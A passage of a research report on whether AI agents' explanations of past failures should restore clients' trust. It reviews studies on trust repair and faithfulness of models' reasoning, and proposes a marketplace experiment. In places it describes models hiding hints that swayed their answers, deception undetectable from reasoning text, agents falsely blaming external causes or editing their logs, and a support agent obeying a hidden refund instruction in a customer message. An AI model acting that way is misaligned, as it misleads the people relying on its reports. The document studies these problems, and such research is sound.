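| The true reason | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation barely reduced the initial loss of trust, but it led to a much fuller recovery. The difference at the end was significant (p = 0.03). The explanation may have affected how players interpreted the robot's later help. Those who knew about the evacuation could see a robot returning to work after an emergency, while the others may have wondered when it would next ignore them.

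A longer questionnaire, given before and after the game, showed a much smaller difference. Average trust fell by 6.4 points without the explanation and by 5.8 with it. Webb and colleagues point out that only the first drop was statistically significant, but the two drops are almost the same size, so this is poor evidence that the explanation made a difference. "I'm busy" is also curt, so a polite refusal as long as the explanation, but without a reason, would have been a better comparison.

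The players could not switch to another partner if they rated the robot poorly, and they needed it for some of the fires. So the experiment shows that stated trust changed after a true explanation, but not whether players would have relied on the robot more. A client that knows the robot's goals should be able to use the same explanation to distinguish a robot that ranks evacuation above fires from an unreliable one. The delay in the recovery may be a human reaction, since a program can update its estimate as soon as the message arrives.

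The cause that a robot gives for its behaviour also affects trust. Webb and colleagues describe a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen, in which a robot departed from a person's directions and then blamed its own integrity, its ability or something external, or gave no explanation. Blaming something external repaired trust the most, and admitting a failure of integrity repaired it the least. This ranking is reasonable if the explanations are true, but an agent that wants to be trusted could exploit it by falsely blaming something external.

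Trust may recover only if the agent has a single failure to explain. Esterwood and Robert tested apologies, denials, promises and explanations from a robot that failed repeatedly. Webb and colleagues report that none of these fully repaired people's belief in the robot's integrity or restored trust to its original level, and suggest that each new failure may have come before trust had time to recover from the last. A simpler possibility is that people were right to believe each explanation less, because every additional failure is evidence that the previous explanation left something out.

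### Short explanations and full ones

The robot in the burning building gave one reason, but many systems could give dozens. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) tested whether people are better off with fewer reasons. BDI stands for belief-desire-intention, the agent design mentioned earlier. A full explanation answers "Why did you do this?" A contrastive one answers "Why did you do this rather than that?" and leaves out everything the two options have in common.

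In Winikoff's example, an agent fetches its own staff card on the way to getting coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation contains six facts, including that the agent wanted kitchen coffee, that a colleague was out of her office and that the agent preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. A contrastive explanation of why it fetched its own card rather than borrowing one needs only two facts, that it had a card and that it preferred using its own. Winikoff generated 1,000 random sets of goals and plans and found that the median contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length once the full explanation exceeded ten facts.

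In the experiment, people read about a robot making pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, in three situations each. Chance determined whether they saw full explanations, contrastive ones or none. These are the median trust ratings, out of 5, for the 104 people in the analysis:

| Explanation | Median trust in the two systems |
|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.5 and 3.67 |
| None | 3.33 and 3.5 |
| Full | between 3.0 and 3.17 for both |

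Contrastive explanations produced significantly more trust than full ones for both systems. Winikoff also writes that full explanations reduced trust compared with giving none, but neither that difference nor the one between contrastive explanations and none was statistically significant. The evidence against full explanations comes from a separate question about whether the system had done what it should. In two of the six situations, people who had read the full explanation were significantly less likely to think it had than people who had read no explanation.

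Winikoff excluded 27 people because their answers to a short and a long set of questions about trust did not match. This is a weakness that could affect all these comparisons, because people answered the questions after reading the explanations. If one kind of explanation made people less consistent, the exclusions would have changed the groups being compared.

Despite the extra trust, people did not consistently prefer shorter answers. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two situations and the full one in two others, and had no clear preference in the rest. In one case, the contrastive explanation gave the reason the robot had turned a pancake with a spatula rather than by tossing it. People may instead have wondered why it turned the pancake at that moment, and the contrastive explanation left out the fact that the pancake was ready. Winikoff recommends letting the listener name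 the alternative. A software client could easily do this by asking the delivery agent, "Why did you use that subcontractor rather than the one you used last week?"

This experiment seems to conflict with the one by Webb and colleagues, where giving an explanation worked better than giving almost none. But the pancake robot and the drone had done nothing wrong, so they had no need to repair trust, whereas the firefighting robot had just refused a request for help. Winikoff mentions a study by Kaptein and colleagues in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendation, perhaps because they contained information that people already had. An explanation may therefore help most after behaviour that the listener didn't expect. A study of self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues is consistent with this. It found that contrastive explanations did not significantly improve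 people's understanding, but did help them decide who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

Winikoff's systems behaved correctly, so higher trust in them was appropriate. To test whether contrastive explanations help people calibrate their trust, an experimenter would also have to include systems that had made a bad choice and check whether the explanation lowered trust in them.

### Reasons for a reputation score

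Nunes and colleagues came closer to measuring calibration. They asked 30 computer science students in Brazil to judge simulated delivery companies, so the experimenters knew each company's true quality. Each student first rated 15 deliveries. A reputation system then ranked three companies, and the student saw either a table of scores or a text giving reasons for the ranking, such as one company being better on price and reliability or having higher recent ratings. The students rated their agreement with the ranking from 1 to 7, then rated it again after seeing each company's true chances of late, lost and damaged parcels.

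A good explanation should leave little reason to change one's mind. The table shows the average change, using the two reputation systems described earlier:

| System and presentation | All rankings | Rankings that the student finally rejected |
|---|---|---|
| FIRE, reasons | 1.81 | 3.15 |
| FIRE, scores | 1.75 | 2.93 |
| TRAVOS, reasons | 1.80 | 2.47 |
| TRAVOS, scores | 1.97 | 3.42 |

Overall, the reasons worked about as well as the scores, although they contained less information. Both persuaded students to accept rankings they later rejected. Reasons for TRAVOS's rankings did this less often, and students given those reasons saw the problem in advance in 35% of such cases.

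Nunes and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the exception. In FIRE, the students had chosen how much weight to give their own experience and other people's. TRAVOS calculates the weights itself, so students could learn from its reasons that a company ranked highly mainly because of other people's opinions, which was useful to those who didn't value such opinions. This fits the theory that an explanation has value when it contains something the listener could not already work out, but they formed the hypothesis after seeing the results.

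The students much preferred the scores, rating them 5.7 out of 7 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.7 for the reasons. Five of them said that text can persuade people in a way that numbers can't, yet the scores had persuaded them just as effectively. Anyone who measured only stated trust would have concluded that the reasons failed. The reverse happened in the experiment by Harbers and colleagues described at the start of this report, where players felt better informed by explanations but finished no faster.

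These reasons explain why a reputation system ranks one company above another, but not why a company's parcels were late, so they would not help a client decide whether to excuse a failure. Nunes and colleagues suggest that software clients could exchange such reasons to recommend providers without revealing their private ratings, but they tested the idea only on people.

### Would software respond the same way?

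Whether a result carries over from people to other agents depends on why people responded as they did. Some of their responses follow from the information in the message. If honest partners use an excuse 2.5 times as often as dishonest ones, the excuse is evidence of honesty. Learning that a ranking rests on strangers' opinions is also evidence about how far to trust it. A client that reasons well should respond to both, whether or not it resembles a person.

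Other responses come from the effort of reading. A conventional program can process six facts as easily as two, so it has no reason to trust a full explanation less than a contrastive one, and it might use the facts that the contrastive one leaves out. Language models are harder to predict. In the experiments by Lorè and colleagues, even irrelevant text changed what small models did, so an explanation's length could affect a model for reasons other than boredom or effort.

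Social motives are the least certain to carry over. People resent a curt refusal and often avoid lying even when it would benefit them. A conventional program has only the reactions its designer gave it. A language model has learned from human writing and may imitate these reactions, but models differ too much for people's average response to predict what each will do. In Chen's game, for example, one early mistake by a teammate made Gemini 3.1 Pro much more cautious but had no such effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

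A program can also be too forgiving in cases where a person would not be. The simulated clients of Miles and Griffiths would excuse a provider's tenth flood as readily as its first, whereas the players in Nottingham cut their cooperation from 52% to 16% when a partner offered the same excuse twice in a row. A designer could guard against this by having a client ask for evidence once a provider reports more accidents than an honest one should expect.

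## Whether agents explain themselves accurately

A client that asks an agent to explain its past behaviour may get an honest answer that is wrong. Suppose an agent prepares market reports from online data, and four of its last ten reports were late. The agent searches its records and finds that all four used the same slow data source. It tells a new client that this source caused the delays and that it now uses a fast one.

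An engineer then reruns the ten jobs, 20 times each with the slow source and 20 times each with the fast one. In each set of 200 runs, 80 reports are late. The agent had used the slow source for its five largest jobs, and their size caused the delays. The agent compares every record with every other, which takes too long on a large job whichever source it uses.

As before, the client gains 1 if the job succeeds and loses 3 if it fails, so it needs a 75% chance of success. From the full record, it would estimate the chance at 7/12, or about 58%, and go elsewhere. If it believes the agent and sets the four failures aside, its estimate rises to 7/8, or 87.5%, and it hires the agent, expecting to gain 0.50 per job. But the agent succeeds only 60% of the time, so the client loses 0.60 per job on average.

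Believing the excuse also makes the client's forecast less accurate. A common measure of error is the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, so a lower score is better. A client that ignored the excuse would score 0.24, one that believed it would score 0.32, and one that always said 50% would score 0.25.

### Lies, mistakes and omissions

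This agent was mistaken. It would have been lying if it had blamed the source when its records showed that the source had worked normally. It could also have misled the client with a true account that left out what mattered. For example, the slow source might really have caused the delays, but the agent might have picked it because it was the cheapest, which is how it picks all its suppliers. In all three cases, the client hears the same explanation and makes the same bad forecast.

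The remedies are different, though. A fine for false excuses may deter a liar, but a mistaken agent doesn't know it has anything to correct. Checking provenance records against witnesses, as in Barakat and colleagues' simulation, would expose an agent that invented a slow source. In this case the source really was slow, so the witnesses would confirm it. To uncover the omission, the client would have to think of asking a further question, such as "Why did you choose that source?"

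### Reading reasons from a log

Some agents keep records that can be used directly to explain what they did. *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2021) gives an example, a simple belief-desire-intention program with a list of plans in order of preference. Each plan specifies the beliefs that must hold for it to be selected, and may include an action. The program repeatedly updates its beliefs from what it perceives, selects the first plan whose required beliefs hold, and carries it out. It records every step, so each action can be traced to a plan, each plan to the beliefs that triggered it, and each belief to an observation or an earlier plan.

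The questioner and the agent use the dialogue to find where their versions of what should have happened differ. In one example, a Mars rover stops at a waypoint instead of driving to collect a sample. The questioner asks why it did not move at time 17, and the rover asks why it should have. The questioner names the plan it expected and its three conditions: the rover was at the waypoint, it had the goal of reaching the sampling site, and the terrain was safe. The rover accepts the first two but replies that the terrain had stopped being safe at time 15. When the questioner asks why, the rover answers that it perceived the change, and the dialogue ends.

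In another example, a robot at a site such as a nuclear waste store inspects the barrels when the questioner expected it to inspect the wall. Both inspections were due, and the dialogue shows that the robot and the questioner ranked the plans differently.

Dennis and Oren prove that these dialogues always end, because each line of questioning moves back in time. They also prove that if the two sides disagree about an action, some line of questioning will trace the disagreement to a missing plan, a different ranking or a different observation. The "human" in their examples was a second program, so the method works between software agents. They did not study how the questioner should revise its beliefs afterwards, or whether it would rely on the agent.

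The method assumes that the agent's record is correct, so it offers no protection against an agent that can edit its own log. Its explanations also go no further back than the agent's observations. If a faulty camera made safe ground look dangerous, "I perceived unsafe terrain" would still be a faithful explanation of why the rover stopped, but a client planning the next mission would need to know about the camera.

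A complete log can also be too technical for the agent or person reading it. Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents*, therefore turn logs into explanations at three levels. The software first converts the log into a narrative, a sequence of events in plain sentences. To explain one event, it selects the earlier events that caused it. Their example is a household robot that fetches beer but must respect a daily limit:

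- At the implementation level, for programmers, the narrative of one refusal has twelve entries, covering details such as which plan the program selected and when it sent its message.
- At the design level, the robot could not achieve its goal of bringing a beer, so it used its plan for handling that failure.
- At the domain level, for users, the robot refused because the request would break the daily limit.

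Every event at a higher level must correspond to at least one event at the level below. If one event explains another at the higher level, the corresponding events below must be connected in the same way. These rules keep the simpler version consistent with the log. Yan and colleagues built the two lower levels but not the domain level, which most clients would want but which needs knowledge about the particular business.

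The robot's code, which comes from a textbook, also shows how a simple explanation can hide a fault. The robot refuses a beer only if its owner has already had more than ten that day, so it will serve an eleventh, refuse the twelfth, and tell its owner that the rules forbid more than ten. "I refused because of the daily limit" accurately explains the refusal but leaves out that the robot has just broken the limit. A programmer could find the error at the implementation level.

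The software's designer must also decide in advance which events count as causes of which others. A log of the market-report agent's work might record how long each comparison took, but the software could not identify the comparisons as a cause unless the designer had included that link.

### What language models leave out

A language model has no list of plans to consult, so it can either write an explanation after it has acted or point to the reasoning text it produced beforehand. Researchers usually test these accounts by changing one thing in a question. In an example from *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026), Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say whether Jordan's motive was to be helpful or to take credit. The researchers then insert the word "secretly". A faithful explanation should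 mention that word if inserting it changes the answer, and leave it out otherwise.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a large test of this kind on the reasoning text of 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without help and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a written hint changed the model's answer to the one suggested. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning text acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint:

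| What the hint claimed | Cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contained this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| This answer came from a stolen answer key | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These figures depend heavily on the judge. A second scoring method gave 82.6% overall, and 97.3% instead of 53.9% for the professor. The wording of the hints may matter too. Chen, Benton and colleagues had earlier found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. Young used more explicit hints and found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1.

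Another company's agent would normally see only a model's final answer, not its reasoning. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 93% of the reasoning texts and none of the answers. Young interprets this as suppression, but the models were told only to select an answer and might have said more if asked why.

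Models may also report some influences more readily than others. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An agent like this would explain its failures to a client but not its successes, and the client needs both explanations to forecast its behaviour.

Reasoning text can be inaccurate even though the model writes it before the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that a simple probe could often predict a model's final answer from its activations before the model wrote any reasoning. When the researchers altered the activations to favour a different answer, the model often changed its answer. Its reasoning then sometimes contained false premises, or premises that did not support the conclusion. This looks more like mistaken self-report than lying, since the model had no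 evidence that its activations had been altered.

It is hard to tell from the text alone whether an agent knew its reasoning was illogical. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet reread its own work in a new session and found an illogical step in all 13 answers where people had confirmed one. The researchers take this as a sign that the strongest models know when they are being illogical. However, the model also reported illogical steps in 40 of the other 56 answers, and a model that recognises an error on rereading may not have known about it while writing.

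Deliberate deception may not be visible in the reasoning either. In *Think Before You Lie* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash read a Gemma model's reasoning, cut off before it revealed its decision, and predicted whether the model would choose honesty. Its predictions were right about 97% of the time when the model went on to be honest, but about 53% of the time, close to chance, when it went on to deceive. In the noisy Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, deliberate defections were detectable from activations but not from a word count of the reasoning.

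Training can make models' explanations more accurate. Cheah and colleagues rewarded two small models for mentioning an inserted word or phrase when it had changed their answer and not otherwise. They scored the models by the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the model mentioned it, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The scores rose from near zero to as much as 0.664. If half of the insertions had changed the answer, a model could get that score by mentioning about 83% of those and 17% of the rest. The improvement carried over to new sets of questions but only weakly to other kinds of influence. A different kind of training taught the models to predict which insertions would change their answers, but they still seldom mentioned those insertions when explaining their answers.

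### Explaining a long failure

Explaining why a long task failed is harder than identifying the effect of a hint in a multiple-choice question, because the agent must find the decisive mistake among dozens of steps. In *BenchTrace*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B records of agents attempting games, household tasks, shopping and travel planning. Both models could usually tell that something had gone wrong. But even when they knew which steps to look at, GPT-4.1 identified the right type of failure only 56% of the time and Qwen 45%. Each got fewer than 30% of the records right from start to finish. Both models are old. The records also came from various agents, so the study tests explaining from records rather than self-knowledge.

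The market-report agent's mistake, misjudging a tool, may be common. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) found that agents working with faulty tools failed mainly because they misdiagnosed the fault. A short hint naming the problem turned most of the failures into successes, but extra computation without the hint did not do the same. The correct explanation changed results as well as beliefs, but it went to the agent that had failed, not to a client deciding whether to hire it.

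### Testing causes by rerunning

An explainer can test a suspected cause by changing it and running the situation again, as the engineer did in the opening example. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called AXIS that does this for simulated traffic. When a user asks why a car changed lanes, a language model can have the simulator remove another vehicle, add one, or make one behave differently. It reads the results, drafts an explanation, and may run another simulation, for up to ten rounds. In one case, the car stayed in its lane when the simulator removed a vehicle that had been merging in front of it, so the explanation named that vehicle as the cause.

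Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenarios. Claude 3.5 read each explanation and tried to pick the car's goal and its next action from four options. Without any explanation, it got 56% of the goals and 53% of the actions right. With explanations, it did as follows:

| Model that wrote the explanation | Goals, no reruns | Goals, with reruns | Actions, no reruns | Actions, with reruns |
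|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 73% | 59% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | 73% | 59% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45% | 64% | 27% | 64% |
| o4-mini | 55% | 68% | 59% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50% | 50% | 59% | 50% |

With reruns, Claude predicted goals better for four of the five models but predicted the next action worse for three. Each percentage has a standard error of about 10 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Claude also rated how well each explanation matched one written by the researchers, and reruns raised this score for all five models. Some of that improvement may come from selection, because AXIS produced an explanation in every round and the researchers reported the one Claude had rated best for correctness and general quality. No people judged the explanations, and Claude had nothing at stake.

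Reruns can also locate a mistake in a language-model agent's work. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives the example of a support agent that reads a customer's message containing a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent decides to obey, and a later step carries out that decision by issuing the refund. To find the decision, Shah's program reruns the agent's choice at each step many times and looks for the last step at which deciding again could still prevent the bad outcome. Models that only read transcripts do poorly at identifying the right step. Shah reports that their best accuracy was about 14% on the benchmark from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). The rerun method found the right step in artificial cases where Shah had planted the cause, but Shah has not measured its accuracy on real failures.

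A rerun must also start from the same situation as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved snapshots of a program at 24 points and restored five copies of each. The copies always agreed with each other, but they behaved differently from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the program's place in its sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference. Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed the problem, so every set of reruns needs an unchanged rerun that is compared with the original.

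Another approach is to test the agent on new jobs. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) take a failure, suggest what triggered it, and build new tasks that keep the trigger but change the subject, data or format. If the same error appears in at least two thirds of the new tasks, they attribute it to the agent rather than to the original task. A client can then tell whether the failure is likely to happen again, but not whether the suggested trigger caused it, because every new task includes that trigger. For example, the market-report agent would still be late on large jobs with a slow source, which would seem to support its excuse, but only large jobs with a fast source could refute it.

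Outside clients will often be unable to run such tests because they need access to the agent and a safe copy of its surroundings. Shah excludes tools with real side effects. If a subcontractor loses a parcel, for example, the client can't repeat the delivery to see whether another subcontractor would have lost it too.

### When a wrong explanation still predicts

A client might not care what really caused a failure, as long as the explanation helps it forecast what the agent will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure explanations by this standard. They asked 18 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and had each explain its answers. Other models then predicted how it would answer a similar question, with and without seeing the explanation. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

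gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

Gain here means the share of errors removed, so a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% is a gain of one third. Over 7,000 pairs of questions, explanations from all 18 models raised accuracy, with gains between 11% and 37%.

This is good evidence that models' explanations contain useful information, but little of it seems to come from self-knowledge. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the average gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model family. A client could therefore get most of the benefit from an explanation by a third party with no stake in the contract.

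Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Inconsistent answers explain some of the failed predictions, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticises existing tests of faithfulness for overlooking this problem. But Mayne and colleagues measured a gain of 36% for Qwen3-32B, and estimate that perfect predictions would have given 78%. The models they tested also had no obvious reason to mislead anyone, unlike an agent trying to win a contract.

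The market-report agent's excuse passes this test as long as the agent keeps choosing its sources as it did before. Four of the five jobs with the slow source were late and none of the five with the fast source were, so a client that expected delays whenever the agent used the slow source would usually be right. The client could use the agent for fast-source jobs and do well, without knowing that job size was the real cause of the delays. The prediction fails once the agent also uses the fast source for large jobs, which is the change it gave the client as a reason to hire it.

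## An experiment that could answer the question

The closest experiments so far either compared agents with and without the ability to talk, or let agents decide when to apologise. A better experiment would randomly assign clients to hear an explanation or not, use explanations that the researchers know to be true or false, and give each client a choice with a known best answer. A small simulated marketplace where clients decide whether to hire a partner that has failed before would be enough.

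### The partners and the client's choice

Each partner is a language-model agent that finds figures in long documents. The partners first do eight real jobs, so their failures are genuine. Half of them do these jobs with a faulty document reader that sometimes drops the last page, and get a working one afterwards. The other half have a working reader throughout, but are always instructed to stop at the first plausible figure. The researchers keep the partners that succeeded six times and failed twice. They rerun the failed jobs without the suspected fault to confirm the cause, then run each partner on many new jobs to measure its current reliability. Suppose they adjust the difficulty of the new jobs until partners with a new reader succeed 90% of the time and partners with bad instructions succeed 50% of the time.

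The client is also a language model. It is told in its instructions that half of the partners with this record had a problem that has since gone away, that the other half still have theirs, and how often each kind succeeds. As in the delivery case, the client gains 1 if the job succeeds and loses 3 if it fails, and can pay 0.60 for a check that catches any failure in time.

The researchers also prepare partners with only two successes in eight. These succeed 50% of the time if their problem has gone and 10% if it hasn't, which puts them well below the threshold for hiring. The table gives the average payoff from each choice:

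| Record | What the client knows about the problem | Chance of success | Hire, no check | Hire and check | Decline | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six of eight | nothing | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | hire and check |
| Six of eight | it has gone | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | hire, no check |
| Six of eight | it remains | 0.50 | −1.00 | −0.10 | 0 | decline |
| Two of eight | nothing | 0.30 | −1.80 | −0.30 | 0 | decline |
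| Two of eight | it has gone | 0.50 | −1.00 | −0.10 | 0 | decline |
| Two of eight | it remains | 0.10 | −2.60 | −0.50 | 0 | decline |

For both records, learning the cause moves the chance of success by 20 percentage points and removes the same amount of doubt, but it changes the best choice only for partners with the better record. A client that hires a partner with the worse record because of a good explanation makes a mistake, even if the explanation is true.

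### What comes with the record

The researchers randomly assign what the client sees besides the record:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Nothing | |
| Placebo | "Jobs three and seven failed because the figures I returned were not the right ones. I completed the other six as requested." |
| True log | Jobs 3 and 7: reader A, last page missing. After job 8: reader B installed. |
| True explanation | "Jobs three and seven failed because my document reader dropped the last page. I have had a new reader since job eight." |
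| False log | the same entries, from a partner with bad instructions |
| False explanation | the same account, from a partner with bad instructions |

The placebo has the form of an explanation but gives no cause. The idea comes from a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which people complied with a request more often if it came with a reason, even an empty one. Mohseni et al. (2018), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, found that most studies of explanations compared them with no explanation, and described a proposal to use placebos instead. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, call the usual comparison flawed because they expect almost any explanation that isn't obviously false to satisfy users more than no explanation.

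Experiments on language models seem to need this control too, as Lorè and colleagues' tests with irrelevant text suggested. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 judge how far wrong a forecast of a household's electricity use would be. Some saw only the data behind the forecast, some also saw a written explanation of it, and some saw an explanation written for a different week. They were right 45%, 48% and 46% of the time, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence, out of 5, was 3.81 with the data alone, 3.95 with the real explanation and 3.90 with the wrong one. The increase in confidence with the wrong explanation narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was not detectably smaller than the increase with the real one.

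An account of another partner's failures wouldn't work as a placebo in the marketplace, because it would still name a cause and so would be a false explanation.

With these groups, the researchers can separate several effects that a simple comparison of explanation with silence would combine:

- Placebo against nothing measures the effect of receiving any text that sounds like a reason.
- True log against placebo measures the effect of the facts.
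- True explanation against true log measures what the wording adds to the facts.
- True against false measures whether the client can tell them apart.

The comparison between the explanation and the log matters most, because if the two work equally well, agents could just exchange records. Guo and colleagues' reasoning implies that an ideal client should treat them alike. In another of Lukassen and colleagues' tests, the models were right 42% of the time with the data alone and 39% when they also had prose describing them, again a difference that could be chance. When the researchers corrupted the data behind the forecasts, the models recognised 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without an explanation but only 15% with one, perhaps because a fluent account made odd figures look normal. These were older models judging forecasts with nothing at stake, so clients choosing a partner may behave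 differently.

This comparison is fair only if the log and the explanation contain exactly the same facts. The partner's own model can turn the log entries into sentences, and the researchers can check that it hasn't added or omitted anything. They also need the false logs, because if only explanations could be false, a client would have good reason to prefer logs regardless of the wording.

### What else a message might suggest

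A language model may read more into a prompt than the researcher intended. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) gives the example of a model that sees a product priced at $8 instead of $5 and assumes that competitors' prices have risen too. Similarly, a client might take silence as a sign that a partner has something to hide. The instructions should therefore say that the marketplace, not the partner, decided by lottery who could send a message and in what form.

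The layout of the prompt can also affect which option a model chooses. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 chose whichever option was in a particular position up to 92% of the time. The researchers should rotate the order of the three choices and use several wordings of each message. They should also run all the groups over the same days, because companies sometimes update their models without notice. If all the placebos ran in March and all the explanations in April, an update could look like an effect of explaining.

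### Claims that the client can verify

In half of the cases, the marketplace keeps its own record of every partner's software, and the client can check a partner's claim against it for free. In the other half, the client has only the partner's word. The groups that receive nothing or a placebo need both versions too, even though they have no claim to verify, because a marketplace that keeps records may seem safer in general, which could make clients more willing to hire regardless of what the partner said.

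The researchers also tell the client in its instructions that half of all claims that a problem has gone are false. An unverifiable claim then carries no information, so the chance of success stays at 0.70 for the better record, and the client should still hire and check. The client can't tell true claims from false ones, so if it hires more often after true ones, the cause is either chance or a clue the researchers accidentally left in the text.

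If the client can verify the claim, it should hire the honest partners without checking their work and decline the others. That would earn it an average of 0.30 per case, compared with 0.10 for checking everyone's work. The researchers should record whether the client asks the marketplace, because being able to ask only helps if it does so.

Hiring should rise after true claims and fall after false ones, so the researchers must report the two results separately. An average over both could show no change even if every client chose perfectly.

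### Varied models, and partners that learn

The clients and partners should run on models from several companies, in every combination, because models start with different expectations of others. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, measured how much 20 models expected a receiver to return in the trust game. They showed a model five past exchanges, asked it to predict the share returned, generated five new exchanges from its answer, and repeated this 30 times. By the end, the predictions reflected the model's own expectations more than the initial examples. GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to what people do, which is return 37% on average. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast expected lower returns. Two other models' predictions clustered around two values, as if they thought there were two types of receiver. The same explanation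 could bring one of these models up to the threshold for hiring and leave another well below it.

So far, the researchers have decided what each partner says. In a real marketplace, partners would learn which excuses help them win jobs. Chen similarly lists the scripted teammate's fixed behaviour as a limitation, because an interactive partner might produce different results.

A second stage of the experiment could therefore run small markets of, say, 20 clients and 20 partners for 50 rounds, in which partners choose their own messages and see which ones have won work. Clients no longer know how many claims are false and have to learn this from results. Suppose that partners with a new reader always say so, and that at first one in five partners with bad instructions makes the same claim. A client that can't verify the claim should put the chance of success at 83% and hire without checking.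 Once more than a third of the partners with bad instructions make the claim, the chance falls below 80% and the client should start checking again. The researchers can compare the round in which clients change their behaviour with the round in which they should have.

### What to measure

The researchers need four measurements for each case. The client first estimates the chance that the partner will succeed at the next job. It then divides 100 points among ten ranges of possible success rates to show how sure it is. For a partner with the better record, a well-calibrated client would put half its points near 90% and half near 50% before it learns the cause. Afterwards, it would put almost all of them near one of those rates.

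The third measurement is whether the client chooses to hire. A separate copy of the model should make this choice, because stating a probability first might affect it. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* also had models forecast their own moves in the trust game. Asking the client to forecast its own choice would show whether a client that expects to hire actually does.

The fourth is the loss, which is how much worse the client's choice pays on average than the best choice it could have made given what it could find out. A client that believes an unverifiable claim and hires without a check averages −0.20 when it could have averaged 0.10, so its loss is 0.30. The loss is the same if the job happens to succeed, because the client was lucky. To compare tasks with different stakes, Chu and Huang divide the loss by the gap between the best and worst choices. This client scores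 1 because it made the worst choice.

### What the possible results would mean

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The stated chance of success rises, but clients with a reason to change their choice don't | Explanations change beliefs but not trust decisions |
| Clients become surer, but their estimates and choices stay the same | Explanations only reduce uncertainty |
| The placebo works as well as a true explanation | Clients respond to the presence of a reason, not to its content |
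| True logs and true explanations have the same effect | The facts do the work, and agents could exchange records instead |
| Explanations change choices more than logs do | Wording matters; the losses show whether it informs clients or merely persuades them |
| Choices move equally for true and false claims that clients could have verified | Explanations increase trust without making it better calibrated |
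| Only verifiable explanations change choices | Clients treat the rest as cheap talk, as they should when half are false |
| Clients hire more partners with the worse record | Explanations lead clients to ignore the odds |
| Choices change and losses fall | Explanations help clients choose |

Several of these results could occur together, and they could differ between models. For example, one model might verify every claim while another accepts them all without checking, so averaging their results wouldn't accurately describe either model.

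### How many cases it would take

Suppose that 40% of clients hire without a check after a placebo, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 55% after a true explanation. By convention, they accept a 5% risk of reporting an effect that doesn't exist, and want an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting one that does. The number of cases for each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

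where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of hiring, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution for those two standards. This gives 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.0225, or about 170 cases per group. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, does this calculation and can also simulate more complicated designs. A rise of only 5 points would take about 1,530 cases per group.

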